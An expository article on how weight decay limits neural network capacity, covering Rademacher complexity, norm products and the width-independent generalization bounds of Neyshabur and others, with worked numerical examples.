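# Weight decay as overall l2 regularization: generalization bounds for neural networks that do not grow with width, and their limits

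## What does it mean to limit a network by the size of its weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives right answers on a collection of examples, in the hope that it will also give right answers on new ones. Many large networks have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels, yet they often do well on new data when trained on real labels. One line of explanation in statistical learning theory is based on the size of the weights rather than their number.

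The most common way to keep weights small is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squares of all the weights during training. For a large family of networks, limiting that sum gives a mathematical guarantee that error on new data can exceed error on the training data by only a bounded amount, and this bound does not grow with the number of neurons in each layer. The guarantee has conditions and a drawback, and explaining them requires some notation.

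### The network and the penalty

A layered network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed function (the activation) to each entry of the result, and repeats. For an input x with D coordinates,

f(x) = W_d σ(W_{d−1} σ( … σ(W_1 x) … )).

The depth d is the number of weight matrices. The activation σ is here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of a matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the width H is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, meaning any layer before the output. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) uses this formula and allows H to be infinite. The formula has no offsets, the constants that many networks add to a neuron's input, but an extra input coordinate fixed at 1 can replace them.

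The number of weights grows quickly with width. A network of depth 3 and width 1,000 that takes 28 by 28 pixel images as input (D = 784) and outputs one number has 784,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,785,000 weights. At width 2,000 it has about 5.6 million.

Write S for the sum of the squares of all these weights. Training with weight decay looks for weights that make

training loss + (λ/2) S

small, where λ is a small positive number that the user picks. The slope of the penalty with respect to a weight w is λw, so each step of plain gradient descent with step size η first multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then makes the correction that the data call for. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 the multiplier is 0.99995, hence "decay". (Some popular optimizers shrink the weights in a way that no longer matches a penalty on S.)

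The theory limits S, whereas in practice training penalizes it. If a network minimizes the penalized objective and its sum of squares is S*, then it also has the lowest training loss of all networks with a sum of squares of at most S*. Any other network within that limit has no larger a penalty, so if it had a lower training loss, its total would be lower too, and the first network would not be the minimizer. The user chooses λ and learns S* only when training ends.

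The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so S is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, and √S is the overall l2 norm of the network. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm, and the difference can grow with the size of the matrix. The two-by-two matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5, while the identity matrix with 100 rows has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10.

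### From training error to test error

A network that memorized its training set would have no training error but might do no better than guessing on new data. The generalization gap, the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data, measures this failure. If we fix a function before seeing any data, the gap is easy to control, because the training error is an average over independent examples and approaches its expected value at a rate of 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. This argument fails for a trained network because training chooses the function after seeing the data. A guarantee must hold simultaneously for every function that training might have chosen, so it depends on how rich that class of functions is.

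Limiting the weights does not obviously make the class less rich. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1 and the network predicts the sign of f(x), dividing all the weights in the last layer by a million shrinks S without changing any prediction. Networks with tiny weights can therefore make all the same predictions as networks with large weights, but they cannot produce large outputs.

The margin of a network f on an example (x, y) is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the output moves further onto the correct side of zero. With more than two classes, the margin is the correct class's output minus the largest of the others. The training margin error at level γ is the fraction of training examples whose margin is below γ, so it counts both mistakes and correct predictions with margins below γ.

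The richness of a class F of functions also needs a number. Learning theorists often use the Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each training input x_1, …, x_m to get random signs ξ_1, …, ξ_m, find the function in F whose outputs agree best with those signs, and average over the tosses:

R_m(F) = E max over f in F of (1/m) (ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_m f(x_m)).

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The signs are random, so a high value means the class can fit noise. A class with a single function has a value of 0, because a fixed function's correlation with random signs averages to 0. A class that can match every pattern of signs with outputs between −1 and 1 has a value of 1.

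Papers define this quantity in slightly different ways. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) uses the form above, while Neyshabur and colleagues put an absolute value around the sum. The two definitions agree exactly for norm-limited networks because the class contains −f whenever it contains f. Reversing the signs of all the weights in W_d turns f into −f and leaves every norm unchanged.

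The standard inequality then runs as follows. Draw m examples independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ training margin error at γ + (2/γ) R_m(F) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

Mohri derives this version in the lecture slides *Support Vector Machines*. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, has √(8 ln(2/δ)/m) as the last term. The difference is small. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Mohri's term is 0.041 and Neyshabur's is 0.054.

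The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof into concentration, symmetrization and a reduction to Rademacher complexity, and the margin version needs one more step. The proof begins by replacing the count of errors with a ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or less, 0 when it is γ or more, and linear in between. The ramp loss is at least the plain error and at most the margin error. The quantity to bound is then the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between the average ramp loss on new data and on the sample.

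- Swapping one training example for another moves that largest gap by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, a result about quantities that no single example can move far, then keeps the gap close to its average value.
- To bound the average value, imagine a second sample of m examples standing in for the new data. The two samples have the same distribution, so exchanging the i-th example of one with the i-th of the other makes no difference on average, and a coin can decide whether to exchange. The coin tosses are the signs ξ. Separating the two samples again gives two copies of the complexity, which is where the 2 comes from.
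- The ramp has slope 1/γ. By a contraction lemma due to Ledoux and Talagrand, passing the functions through a ramp of that slope multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ.

The 3 in Mohri's bound and the 2 inside its logarithm come from a second use of McDiarmid's inequality, which replaces the average complexity over samples with the complexity of the observed sample. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked the concentration and symmetrization steps in the proof assistant Lean, so errors in this part of the theory are very unlikely.

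The inequality gives an upper limit on test error only for functions that already do well on the training data. A class containing only the zero function has complexity 0 but is useless. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note more generally, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, that a small class prevents a large gap between training and test error but cannot prevent high training error. They also consider it unsettled, even after much work, whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks at all.

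### Linear predictors, worked through

The simplest case shows the whole mechanism. A linear predictor is f(x) = w·x, a network of depth 1, and a limit on its weight decay penalty is a limit on the length of w. Let ‖w‖ ≤ M (so S ≤ M²) and let every input have length at most B. Since w does not depend on which term of the sum it multiplies, it comes out in front:

R_m = (1/m) E max over ‖w‖ ≤ M of w·(ξ_1 x_1 + … + ξ_m x_m).

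For a given vector v, the largest value of w·v with ‖w‖ ≤ M is M‖v‖, which w reaches by pointing in the direction of v. Therefore

R_m = (M/m) E ‖ξ_1 x_1 + … + ξ_m x_m‖.

The average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square (Jensen's inequality), so it is enough to work out the average squared length. Multiplying out the square gives the terms ‖x_i‖² and the cross terms ξ_i ξ_j x_i·x_j. Two independent coin tosses agree as often as they disagree, so every cross term averages to zero. What remains is

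R_m ≤ (M/m) √(‖x_1‖² + … + ‖x_m‖²) ≤ (M/m) √(mB²) = MB/√m.

This bound no longer depends on the number of coordinates, which equals the number of weights. Sonoda and colleagues also include it among their computer-checked results.

Suppose there are two inputs, both of length 1, and M = 1. If they are perpendicular, ξ_1 x_1 + ξ_2 x_2 has length √2 for every outcome of the coin flips, so the complexity is √2/2, or about 0.71, which equals the bound of 1/√2. If the two inputs coincide, the sum has length 2 or 0 with equal probability and the complexity is 0.5. It is lower because the class cannot fit opposite labels on the same input. For any m, perpendicular inputs of length B give the highest complexity, which equals MB/√m, so no bound that depends only on M, B and m can be smaller.

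With M = 2, B = 1, a margin of γ = 0.5, m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity is at most 2/100 = 0.02. The middle term of the inequality is then 2 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.08 and the confidence term is 0.041, so with 95% probability the test error exceeds the training margin error by at most about 0.12. This bound is the same for ten coordinates as for ten million. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the excess. At M = 25, the middle term reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 1. The bound depends on M and γ only through the ratio M/γ, so dividing all the weights by a million doesn't improve it, because the margins shrink by the same factor.

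The inequality requires M to be fixed before the data are seen, but weight decay determines the length of w only during training. The usual fix is to apply the inequality to M = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on simultaneously, dividing the permitted failure probability among them. This at most doubles M and slightly increases the confidence term.

### Counting weights instead

An older approach measures a class by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear predictors on D coordinates, this is essentially D. Mohri gives the corresponding bound, in which √(2(D+1) ln(em/(D+1))/m) replaces the complexity term. With m = 10,000 examples, this term is 0.34 for 100 coordinates and 0.81 for 1,000, and it passes 1 at around 1,900. The norm-based term in the example above stays at 0.08 throughout. With only ten coordinates, however,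 the VC term is 0.13, far smaller than the norm-based term for weights of length 25.

For networks, counting runs out much sooner than the sizes people use. Neyshabur gives an elementary version of the argument. If a computer stores each of N weights in 32 bits, there are at most 2 to the power 32N different networks. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a gap above t at no more than e to the power −2mt². Adding up over all the networks gives, with probability 1 − δ,

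gap ≤ √((32 N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

which exceeds 1 once there is more than one weight for every eleven examples. The width-1,000 network above, trained on 60,000 images, gets a bound of about 18 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Dropping the assumption about 32 bits does not help much, since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is, up to logarithmic factors, its number of weights times its depth.

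A cleverer count would not do better for networks large enough to fit random labels, and Neyshabur notes that networks in practical use often are. With coin-flip labels, such a network has training error 0 and test error one half. A bound that depends only on the architecture and on m has to hold for these labels as well as for real ones, so it can never fall below one half. The bound therefore has to depend on something about the particular trained network, and the size of its weights is an obvious candidate.

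Bounds that count weights were reasonable for the networks of their time. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1988), Baum and Haussler showed that a network whose neurons output only 0 or 1 needs roughly as many examples as its number of weights divided by the acceptable error. For 10% error, that means about ten examples per weight.

### Shattering with a margin

The fat-shattering dimension is also found by counting, but it takes the size of the outputs into account. Most proofs that learning requires a certain number of examples use it. A class of functions shatters k points at scale γ if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every one of the 2^k ways of labelling the points +1 or −1, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at each point labelled +1 and at least γ below it at each point labelled −1. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ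 is the largest such k. The VC dimension is defined the same way, except that the levels are all zero and no distance from them is required.

Mohri's slides give a short proof for linear predictors with the levels at zero. If w achieves margin γ on all k points under the labelling y, adding up the k margins gives kγ ≤ w·(y_1 x_1 + … + y_k x_k) ≤ M ‖y_1 x_1 + … + y_k x_k‖. The cross terms vanish as before when we average over all labellings, so the average of the right-hand side is at most MB√k. Hence k ≤ (MB/γ)². With M = 2, B = 1 and γ = 0.5, k is at most 16, even if the space has a million dimensions.

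To learn a class at a given margin, any method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the class's fat-shattering dimension at that margin. Suppose the class shatters k points at that margin, the data come uniformly from those points, and coin tosses have fixed their labels. After k/2 examples, at least half the points are still unseen, and the class can fit every labelling of them equally well. Any guess at an unseen point's label is wrong half the time on average, so the expected error is at least a quarter.

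### Bartlett's result and the question of 2015

Peter Bartlett carried this over to networks in the 1990s. As Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), put the puzzle, neural networks often performed well on training sets considerably smaller than the number of their weights. The paper treats networks of sigmoid units, whose activation is bounded and changes smoothly, and requires the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights to add up to at most A. For a network of depth d and a fixed margin, the test error then exceeds an estimate from the training set by at most about

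(cA)^{d(d+1)/2} √(ln D / m),

where c is a constant and further logarithmic factors are left out. The number of neurons does not appear. The proof bounds the fat-shattering dimension layer by layer, and one of its examples is telling: two-layer networks with small weights and any number of neurons have infinite VC dimension, yet their fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and early stopping, because minimizing the resulting bound amounts to minimizing a training error plus a penalty on the weights. The full version appeared in 1998.

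Bartlett's result supports weight decay only loosely, because weight decay limits a sum of squares while Bartlett's condition limits a sum of absolute values. A neuron with 1,000 incoming weights of 0.0316 each has a sum of squares of about 1 but a sum of absolute values of 31.6, or about √1,000. Converting a limit on squares into a limit on absolute values can therefore multiply the limit by up to √H per neuron, which makes the bound depend on width again. The bound also grows steeply with depth. If cA = 2, its leading factor is 64 at depth 3 and 32,768 at depth 5. Finally, the result assumes a bounded activation function, and the ReLU, unlike the sigmoid, is unbounded.

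So for nearly two decades there was no width-independent guarantee for weight decay itself beyond shallow networks. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, earlier results that did not depend on network size covered only limits on each neuron's sum of absolute weights, at any depth, and limits on each neuron's sum of squared weights, in two-layer networks. They asked whether a norm of the weights alone could control a network's capacity, even if the network were infinitely wide. They showed that the sum of squares of all the weights could do so at any fixed depth, though the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

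## How does one budget for all the weights limit each layer?

Weight decay sets one limit for the whole network and leaves open how the layers share it. A single layer could use up almost all of S. The proofs behind the guarantee, however, depend on how much a network can enlarge its input between the first layer and the output, and for that the layers' norms multiply. The relevant quantity is the norm product

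P = ‖W_1‖_F · ‖W_2‖_F · … · ‖W_d‖_F,

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm of W. Each matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, and hence by at most its Frobenius norm. The ReLU never makes a vector longer, because all it does is replace some entries with zero. An input of length B therefore produces an output of size at most PB. To see what a limit on S does to the layers, then, one has to see what it does to P.

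### From a sum to a product

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the average of d non-negative numbers is at least the d-th root of their product, with equality only if the numbers are all the same. For two numbers a and b it follows from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. For more, it follows from the shape of the logarithm, whose curve bends downwards, so that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applied to the squared norms of the layers, the inequality gives

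P^{2/d} ≤ (‖W_1‖_F² + … + ‖W_d‖_F²)/d = S/d, and so P ≤ (S/d)^{d/2}.

This holds for any weights and, as Neyshabur and colleagues note, for any activation function. A network of depth 3 with S = 12 has P at most 4^{3/2} = 8, and reaches 8 when every layer has norm 2. If one layer takes a norm of 3.4, its square uses 11.56 of the 12, the other two layers must share 0.44, and P can be at most about 0.75. No layer has a fixed allowance, but a layer that takes much more than its share forces the others down. (The exponent d/2 has large effects in deep networks, which come up in the section on depth.)

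The inequality can be loose for particular weights. If two layers have norms 6 and 1.5, their squares add up to S = 38.25, which limits P to about 19.1, while P is only 9. This doesn't matter much for a ReLU network, because rescaling its layers can make the two sides equal without changing the function it computes. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any positive c. Halving every weight in the first layer therefore halves the output of every hidden neuron, and doubling every weight in the second layer restores the original output. Both layers now have norm 3, the sum of squares is 18, and the bound is (18/2)^1 = 9, which equals P.

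The same rescaling works at any depth. Multiplying each W_k by P^{1/d}/‖W_k‖_F gives every layer norm P^{1/d}, and the function stays the same because the d factors multiply to 1. The new sum of squares is d·P^{2/d}, so the inequality holds with equality. (If some layer is entirely zero, the function is zero too, and setting all the weights to zero represents it with S = 0.) With norms 8, 1 and 1, for example, S is 66 and the inequality bounds P by about 103. Rebalancing the norms to 2, 2 and 2 lowers S to 12 and the bound to 8, which is the true product.

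It follows that the ReLU functions of depth d with a sum of squares of at most S are exactly those with a norm product of at most (S/d)^{d/2}. A proof can therefore use P throughout and convert the result to S at the end without weakening it. For a sigmoid network, a limit on S still limits P, but the converse fails because the sigmoid does not allow the rescaling.

Training with weight decay also tends to balance the layers. If one layer has a larger norm than another, scaling the larger down slightly and the smaller up by the same factor lowers S without changing the training loss. So wherever the gradient of the penalized objective is zero, all the layers have the same Frobenius norm. Neyshabur and colleagues report from informal experience that S and P behave rather differently as training objectives, even though they agree at the optimum.

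### Neuron by neuron

Balanced layers need not be the cheapest way to represent a function. Consider a network of depth 2 with one output,

f(x) = v_1 σ(u_1·x) + … + v_H σ(u_H·x),

in which hidden neuron j has incoming weights u_j and outgoing weight v_j. Suppose there are two hidden neurons. The first has incoming weights of length 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. Both layers have norm √17, so they are in balance, and S = 34. But each neuron can be rescaled separately. Giving both neurons an incoming length of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 leaves the function unchanged and reduces S to 16.

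In general, neuron j contributes ‖u_j‖² + v_j² to S, and by the inequality for two numbers this is at least 2‖u_j‖|v_j|. Rescaling the neuron until its incoming length equals the size of its outgoing weight achieves equality. The product ‖u_j‖|v_j| has a simple meaning: it is the outgoing weight that the neuron would have if its incoming weights had length 1. Writing a_j for that outgoing weight, with its sign,

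smallest S that represents f = 2 × smallest value of |a_1| + … + |a_H|,

where the minimum on the right runs over all ways of writing f with hidden neurons of unit length. In the example the a_j are 4 and 4, and 2 × 8 = 16.

This is Theorem 10 of Neyshabur and colleagues, with one correction. The printed theorem has the overall norm √S on the left, but the proof minimizes the sum of squares, S. Scaling shows that S is right. Multiplying f by 4 multiplies the a_j by 4. It also multiplies the smallest S by 4, since doubling every weight in both layers gives 4f, but it only doubles √S.

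The penalty on squares has thus become an l1 penalty, a penalty on absolute values, with one term per neuron. Removing a neuron with a_j = 0.01 lowers S by 0.02. If the penalty were a_j² instead, removing the neuron would lower it by only 0.0001, and almost any improvement in fit would justify keeping the neuron. The l1 penalty per unit of strength does not fall as a neuron gets weaker, so a neuron that contributes too little is removed completely. Weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network therefore tends to produce solutions that use few distinct neurons, even though the sum of squares does not group weights by neuron.

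The l1 form also suggests why width does not matter. A neuron with incoming length 3 and outgoing weight 3 has a penalty of 3² + 3² = 18. Nine copies of it, each rescaled to incoming length 1 and outgoing weight 1, together compute the same function and have the same total penalty, 9 × (1² + 1²) = 18. Under a penalty on a_j², the single neuron would have a penalty of 81 and the nine copies a total of 9, so a wide enough network could represent the function with a penalty close to zero.

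Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed training networks of this kind in 2005, under the name "convex neural networks". The method puts every possible hidden neuron of some family into an infinitely wide hidden layer, fixes all the incoming weights, and learns only the outgoing weights under an l1 penalty. The output depends linearly on the outgoing weights, so with an ordinary convex loss the whole problem is convex, and any local minimum is a global one. Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem shows that this is equivalent to weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width when the family is all neurons with incoming weights of length at most 1. Although the problem is convex, finding the next useful neuron among infinitely many can be computationally hard.

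### Which classes are convex

A class of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This is separate from whether the training loss is a convex function of the weights, which it is not for networks with two or more layers.

With two layers, the class of networks whose squared weights sum to at most S is convex. Placing two networks from the class side by side and halving all the outgoing weights gives a network that computes the average of the two functions. Its sum of |a_j| is the average of the two original sums, so it is still at most S/2.

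With more than two layers, the same construction exceeds the budget. Suppose both networks are balanced, with norm r in every layer. When they are placed side by side, each of the first d − 1 layers has norm √2·r, since the squares add, and the last layer, with its weights halved, has norm r/√2. The product of the norms is 2^{(d−2)/2} r^d, which equals the original r^d at depth 2 but is 1.41 times as large at depth 3 and twice as large at depth 4.

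That shows only that one construction fails. Neyshabur and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for convexity, which a penalty on the sum of p-th powers of all the weights meets if p is at least the depth d. For squares, this means at most two layers. Raising p does not help, because three or more layers require p > 2, and the paper shows that such penalties leave the capacity of the class infinite unless something else limits the width. It left open whether the deeper classes under weight decay are convex.

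Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove that at depth 3 or more, the average of two functions that fit a budget may not fit it, for networks with at least two inputs and two outputs. For example, let one function send (x_1, x_2) to (σ(x_1), 0) and another send it to (0, σ(x_2)). A chain of d weights, all equal to 1, computes either function, so both fit a budget of S = d. Running the two chains side by side with every weight equal to 2^{−1/d} computes their average, (σ(x_1)/2, σ(x_2)/2), and gives S = 2d·2^{−2/d} = d·2^{1−2/d}. At depth 2 this equals the budget of 2, but it is 3.78 at depth 3, where the budget is 3, and 5.66 at depth 4, where the budget is 4.

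No ReLU network can compute the average with S below d·2^{1−2/d}. Ongie and Parhi show that wherever a ReLU network has a derivative, the product of the derivative matrix's two largest singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) is at most (S/2d)^d. Where x_1 and x_2 are both positive, the average stretches both directions by 1/2, so (S/2d)^d must be at least 1/4, which gives the bound on S.

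This example depends on the condition on outputs, because the chains can merge if the network adds the two coordinates into a single output. At depth 3, the first layer can have two neurons, the second can have one neuron that averages them, and the last can have a weight of 1. These layers have norms √2, 1/√2 and 1. The product of the norms is 1, so balancing gives S = 3, which is within budget. The theorem does not settle whether the deeper classes are convex for networks with one output, the usual form for two-class problems.

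A Rademacher complexity bound for the weight decay class also holds for its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its functions, so the class's lack of convexity cannot make the bound tighter. For fixed signs ξ, the sum in the Rademacher complexity is linear in f, so its value at a weighted average of functions never exceeds its largest value at the functions themselves. Adding all such averages to a class therefore leaves its complexity the same.

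### A quasi-norm beyond two layers

Ongie and Parhi assign to each function the smallest value of S/d among all ReLU networks of depth d that compute it, whatever their width. They extend this definition to functions that such networks can only approach in the limit. Their version of S leaves out the offsets, so adding a constant to a function doesn't change the number assigned to it.

A norm on functions must be non-negative and zero only for the zero function. It must also scale with the function, so that multiplying the function by a number multiplies its norm by that number's absolute value, and it must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The sum of squared weights, S, fails the scaling requirement at depths above 2. Multiplying every layer of a depth-d network by a positive number a multiplies the output by a^d but S by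 only a². Doubling a function therefore multiplies the smallest S needed to represent it by 2 at depth 2, by 1.59 at depth 3 and by 1.15 at depth 10.

Raising S/d to the power d/2 repairs the scaling. The result is the smallest norm product P, the quantity from the balancing argument. But now the triangle inequality gives way. The two functions in the example above have P = 1 each. Their sum, (σ(x_1), σ(x_2)), has a smallest S of 2d and so a smallest P of 2^{d/2}. That is 2 at depth 2, as the triangle inequality permits, but 2.83 at depth 3 and 4 at depth 4. What does hold at every depth is the weaker inequality

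P(f + g) ≤ 2^{d/2−1} (P(f) + P(g)),

where P(f) stands for the smallest norm product that represents f. A quantity that scales correctly and obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant factor is a quasi-norm. (Because constants are free, Ongie and Parhi also take the function's size at one fixed input into account to get a full quasi-norm.) The example meets the inequality with equality, so the constant cannot be smaller. They leave open whether some true norm agrees with this quasi-norm up to constant factors.

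A network without an activation function computes a single matrix, the product of its layers. The smallest S/d for that matrix is known to be the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/d. For a matrix with singular values 16 and 1, the sum is 17 at depth 2, 5 at depth 4 and 3 at depth 8. As the depth grows, the sum approaches 2, the number of nonzero singular values, which is the matrix's rank. Weight decay on a deep linear network is thus close to a penalty on rank and depends very little on the size of the singular values. For ReLU networks, Ongie and Parhi show that the limit of the smallest S/d as depth grows is at least the largest rank of the function's derivative. Jacot conjectures that, for networks of finite width, this limit is the smallest number of intermediate coordinates through which the function can pass.

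Ongie and Parhi prove that, with m training examples, some network with at most m² neurons in each hidden layer minimizes the training loss plus the weight decay penalty over networks of every width. For 60,000 images that limit is 3.6 billion neurons per layer, so the result shows that a finite width is enough but doesn't help in choosing one.

### The path norm

Another measure of the weights, the path norm, multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products over all routes. Neyshabur and colleagues introduced it as a regularizer. The rescaling that distorts S does not affect the path norm, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the product along every route unchanged.

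*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) proves that a version of the path norm is also at most (S/d)^{d/2}, where S includes the squares of the first layer's offsets. In this version, routes start at the neurons of the first hidden layer, and each of these neurons contributes the length of its incoming weights or the size of its offset, whichever is larger. The paper states the result for first-layer neurons whose incoming weights have length at most 1 and whose offsets lie between −1 and 1.

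Let s be the vector of first-layer lengths. The path norm is |W_d| |W_{d−1}| … |W_2| s, where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. Its size is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of these factors. Taking absolute values can increase a matrix's spectral norm, but it does not change the Frobenius norm. The length of s is at most the Frobenius norm of the first layer with its offsets included, so the path norm is at most P. The result then follows from the first inequality of this section. For this version of the path norm, the proof does not use the limits on the first layer's weights and offsets.

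Using the length of each neuron's incoming weights, rather than the sum of their absolute values, matters. Suppose a single hidden neuron has four incoming weights of 0.5, which have length 1, and an outgoing weight of 1. Then S = 2 and (S/2)^1 = 1, which matches Nakhleh and Nowak's path norm. Multiplying the absolute weights along each of the four routes from the inputs and adding the products gives 2. In general, this sum can exceed the path norm by a factor of up to √D, where D is the number of inputs, which is a factor of 28 for images of 784 pixels.

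For two layers without offsets, Nakhleh and Nowak's path norm is the sum of the |a_j|. In the two-neuron example, it is 8 both before and after rescaling, while S/2 falls from 17 to 8. For deeper networks, the smallest path norm among networks that represent a function, extended to limits of networks, is a true norm, so the functions whose norm is at most a given bound form a convex class at every depth. With the first layer normalized as in their result, the class with bound 1 contains every network with S at most d, so any complexity bound for the path norm also applies to weight decay.

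## Why does the guarantee not grow with width?

A limit on S is also a limit on the norm product P, so the guarantee comes down to bounding the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose norm product is at most P. Neyshabur and colleagues did this by induction on depth. For ReLU networks of depth d with one output and any width, on inputs of length at most B, their argument gives

R_m ≤ 2^{d−1} · P · B/√m ≤ 2^{d−1} (S/d)^{d/2} B/√m.

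The factor B/√m is the complexity bound for linear predictors whose weight vector has length 1. The network's complexity bound does not depend on the width H, even logarithmically. With depth 3, S = 12, B = 1 and 60,000 examples, P is at most 8 and the complexity is at most 4 × 8/245 = 0.13. At a margin of 1, the test error exceeds the training margin error by at most 0.26 plus a confidence term of 0.02, at any width.

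(The paper prints the version in S twice, with constants that are too large by a factor of √d in one place and 2 in the other. Both also contain an extra √2, which comes from a general inequality for linear predictors that the l2 case does not need. Putting P ≤ (S/d)^{d/2} into the product form gives the bound above.)

A learner therefore doesn't need to fix the width in advance. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) studies learners that consider networks of every width and trade off squared error on the sample against S. It proves that if some depth-3 network approximates the target function with S polynomial in the input dimension, then a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the function.

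### Removing the output layer

The proof shows that adding a layer at most doubles the complexity. The layers are first rescaled so that the output layer has norm P and every other layer has norm 1. The class is then P times the class whose layers all have Frobenius norm at most 1, and its complexity is P times as large. It is therefore enough to bound the complexity of the smaller class by 2^{d−1} B/√m.

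Let h(x) be the list of outputs of the last hidden layer, so that f(x) = w·h(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. For fixed random signs ξ, the quantity to maximize is

ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_m f(x_m) = w·(ξ_1 h(x_1) + … + ξ_m h(x_m)).

As with linear predictors, the best w points in the direction of the vector in brackets, and the largest value is that vector's length.

The bound could become dependent on width at this point, because the vector has one coordinate per hidden neuron and vectors with more coordinates tend to be longer. If all H coordinates were equal to 3, the length would be 3√H. The proof has to show that a Frobenius limit on the last hidden layer rules out this growth with H.

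### Why one neuron is the worst case

Write u_j for the incoming weights of neuron j in the last hidden layer and g(x) for the values that this layer receives, which at depth 2 are simply the input x. Neuron j outputs σ(u_j·g(x)). Its coordinate in the vector is

ξ_1 σ(u_j·g(x_1)) + … + ξ_m σ(u_j·g(x_m)).

By homogeneity, this equals ‖u_j‖ times the value that the neuron would give if its incoming weights had length 1. Call the size of that value A_j. It measures how well a neuron pointing in the direction of u_j agrees with the random signs, regardless of how large its weights are. The squared length of the whole vector is then

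‖u_1‖² A_1² + … + ‖u_H‖² A_H².

The Frobenius limit means that ‖u_1‖² + … + ‖u_H‖² ≤ 1. The squared length is therefore at most a weighted average of the A_j², which cannot exceed the largest A_j². The network reaches this maximum when its best neuron has all the allowed norm and the others are set to zero.

Suppose one direction has agreement 3 and another has agreement 2. Splitting the budget evenly between them gives a squared length of 9/2 + 4/2 = 6.5, so a length of about 2.55. Putting the whole budget on the first neuron gives a length of 3. If both directions had agreement 3, the even split would also give 3, so extra neurons can at best match the single best neuron.

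Golowich and colleagues state this step as a separate lemma. It holds separately for each pattern of signs and each choice of the lower layers, so the best neuron may differ between patterns. This doesn't affect the bound, because the Rademacher complexity takes a separate maximum for each pattern. The lemma shows only that no network in the class matches a fixed pattern of random signs better than the best network with a single neuron in its last hidden layer. It does not imply that a single hidden neuron can compute every function in the class.

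### Where the factor of 2 comes from

After this step, the quantity to bound is the average over the signs of

max |ξ_1 σ(u·g(x_1)) + … + ξ_m σ(u·g(x_m))|,

where u is a single vector of length at most 1 and the maximum also runs over the lower layers. Without σ, the expression u·g(x) is an ordinary network of depth d − 1 with norm at most 1 in every layer. If σ could simply go, the average would be m times the complexity of that shallower class. The contraction lemma permits this at the price of a factor of 2.

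Without the absolute value, removing σ costs nothing. Take one example at a time. Fix every sign except ξ_1 and write T(f) for the rest of the sum, where f stands for a network u·g. Averaging over the two values of ξ_1 gives half the largest value, over pairs f and f′, of

T(f) + T(f′) + σ(f(x_1)) − σ(f′(x_1)).

The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the last difference is at most |f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. Because f and f′ are interchangeable, dropping the absolute value does not change the maximum. This leaves the same average with σ removed from the first example. Repeating the step for the other examples removes σ everywhere.

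The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value. The class contains the zero function, so neither the largest z nor the largest −z can be negative, and the largest |z| is at most their sum. Reversing all the random signs swaps the two terms, so they have the same average. The absolute value is needed because a neuron's outgoing weight can be negative even though its ReLU output cannot, so the neuron can match either the signs or their opposites.

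The complexity can rise from one layer to the next. For the three inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), averaging over the signs gives a complexity of 0.57 for linear predictors of length 1 and 0.63 for two-layer ReLU networks with norm 1 in each layer. The difference comes from the signs (−, −, +) and their opposites. A linear function's value at the third input is the sum of its values at the first two, so its sum with these signs is always 0. A ReLU neuron with weights (0.71, −0.71) outputs 0.71, 0 and 0 on the three inputs, so with an outgoing weight of −1 its sum with the signs (−, −, +) is 0.71.

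That is an increase of a tenth, far less than a doubling. However, Golowich and colleagues note that the factor of 2 in the contraction lemma cannot be removed in general. They found a way to keep these factors from multiplying across layers, which concerns how the bound depends on depth.

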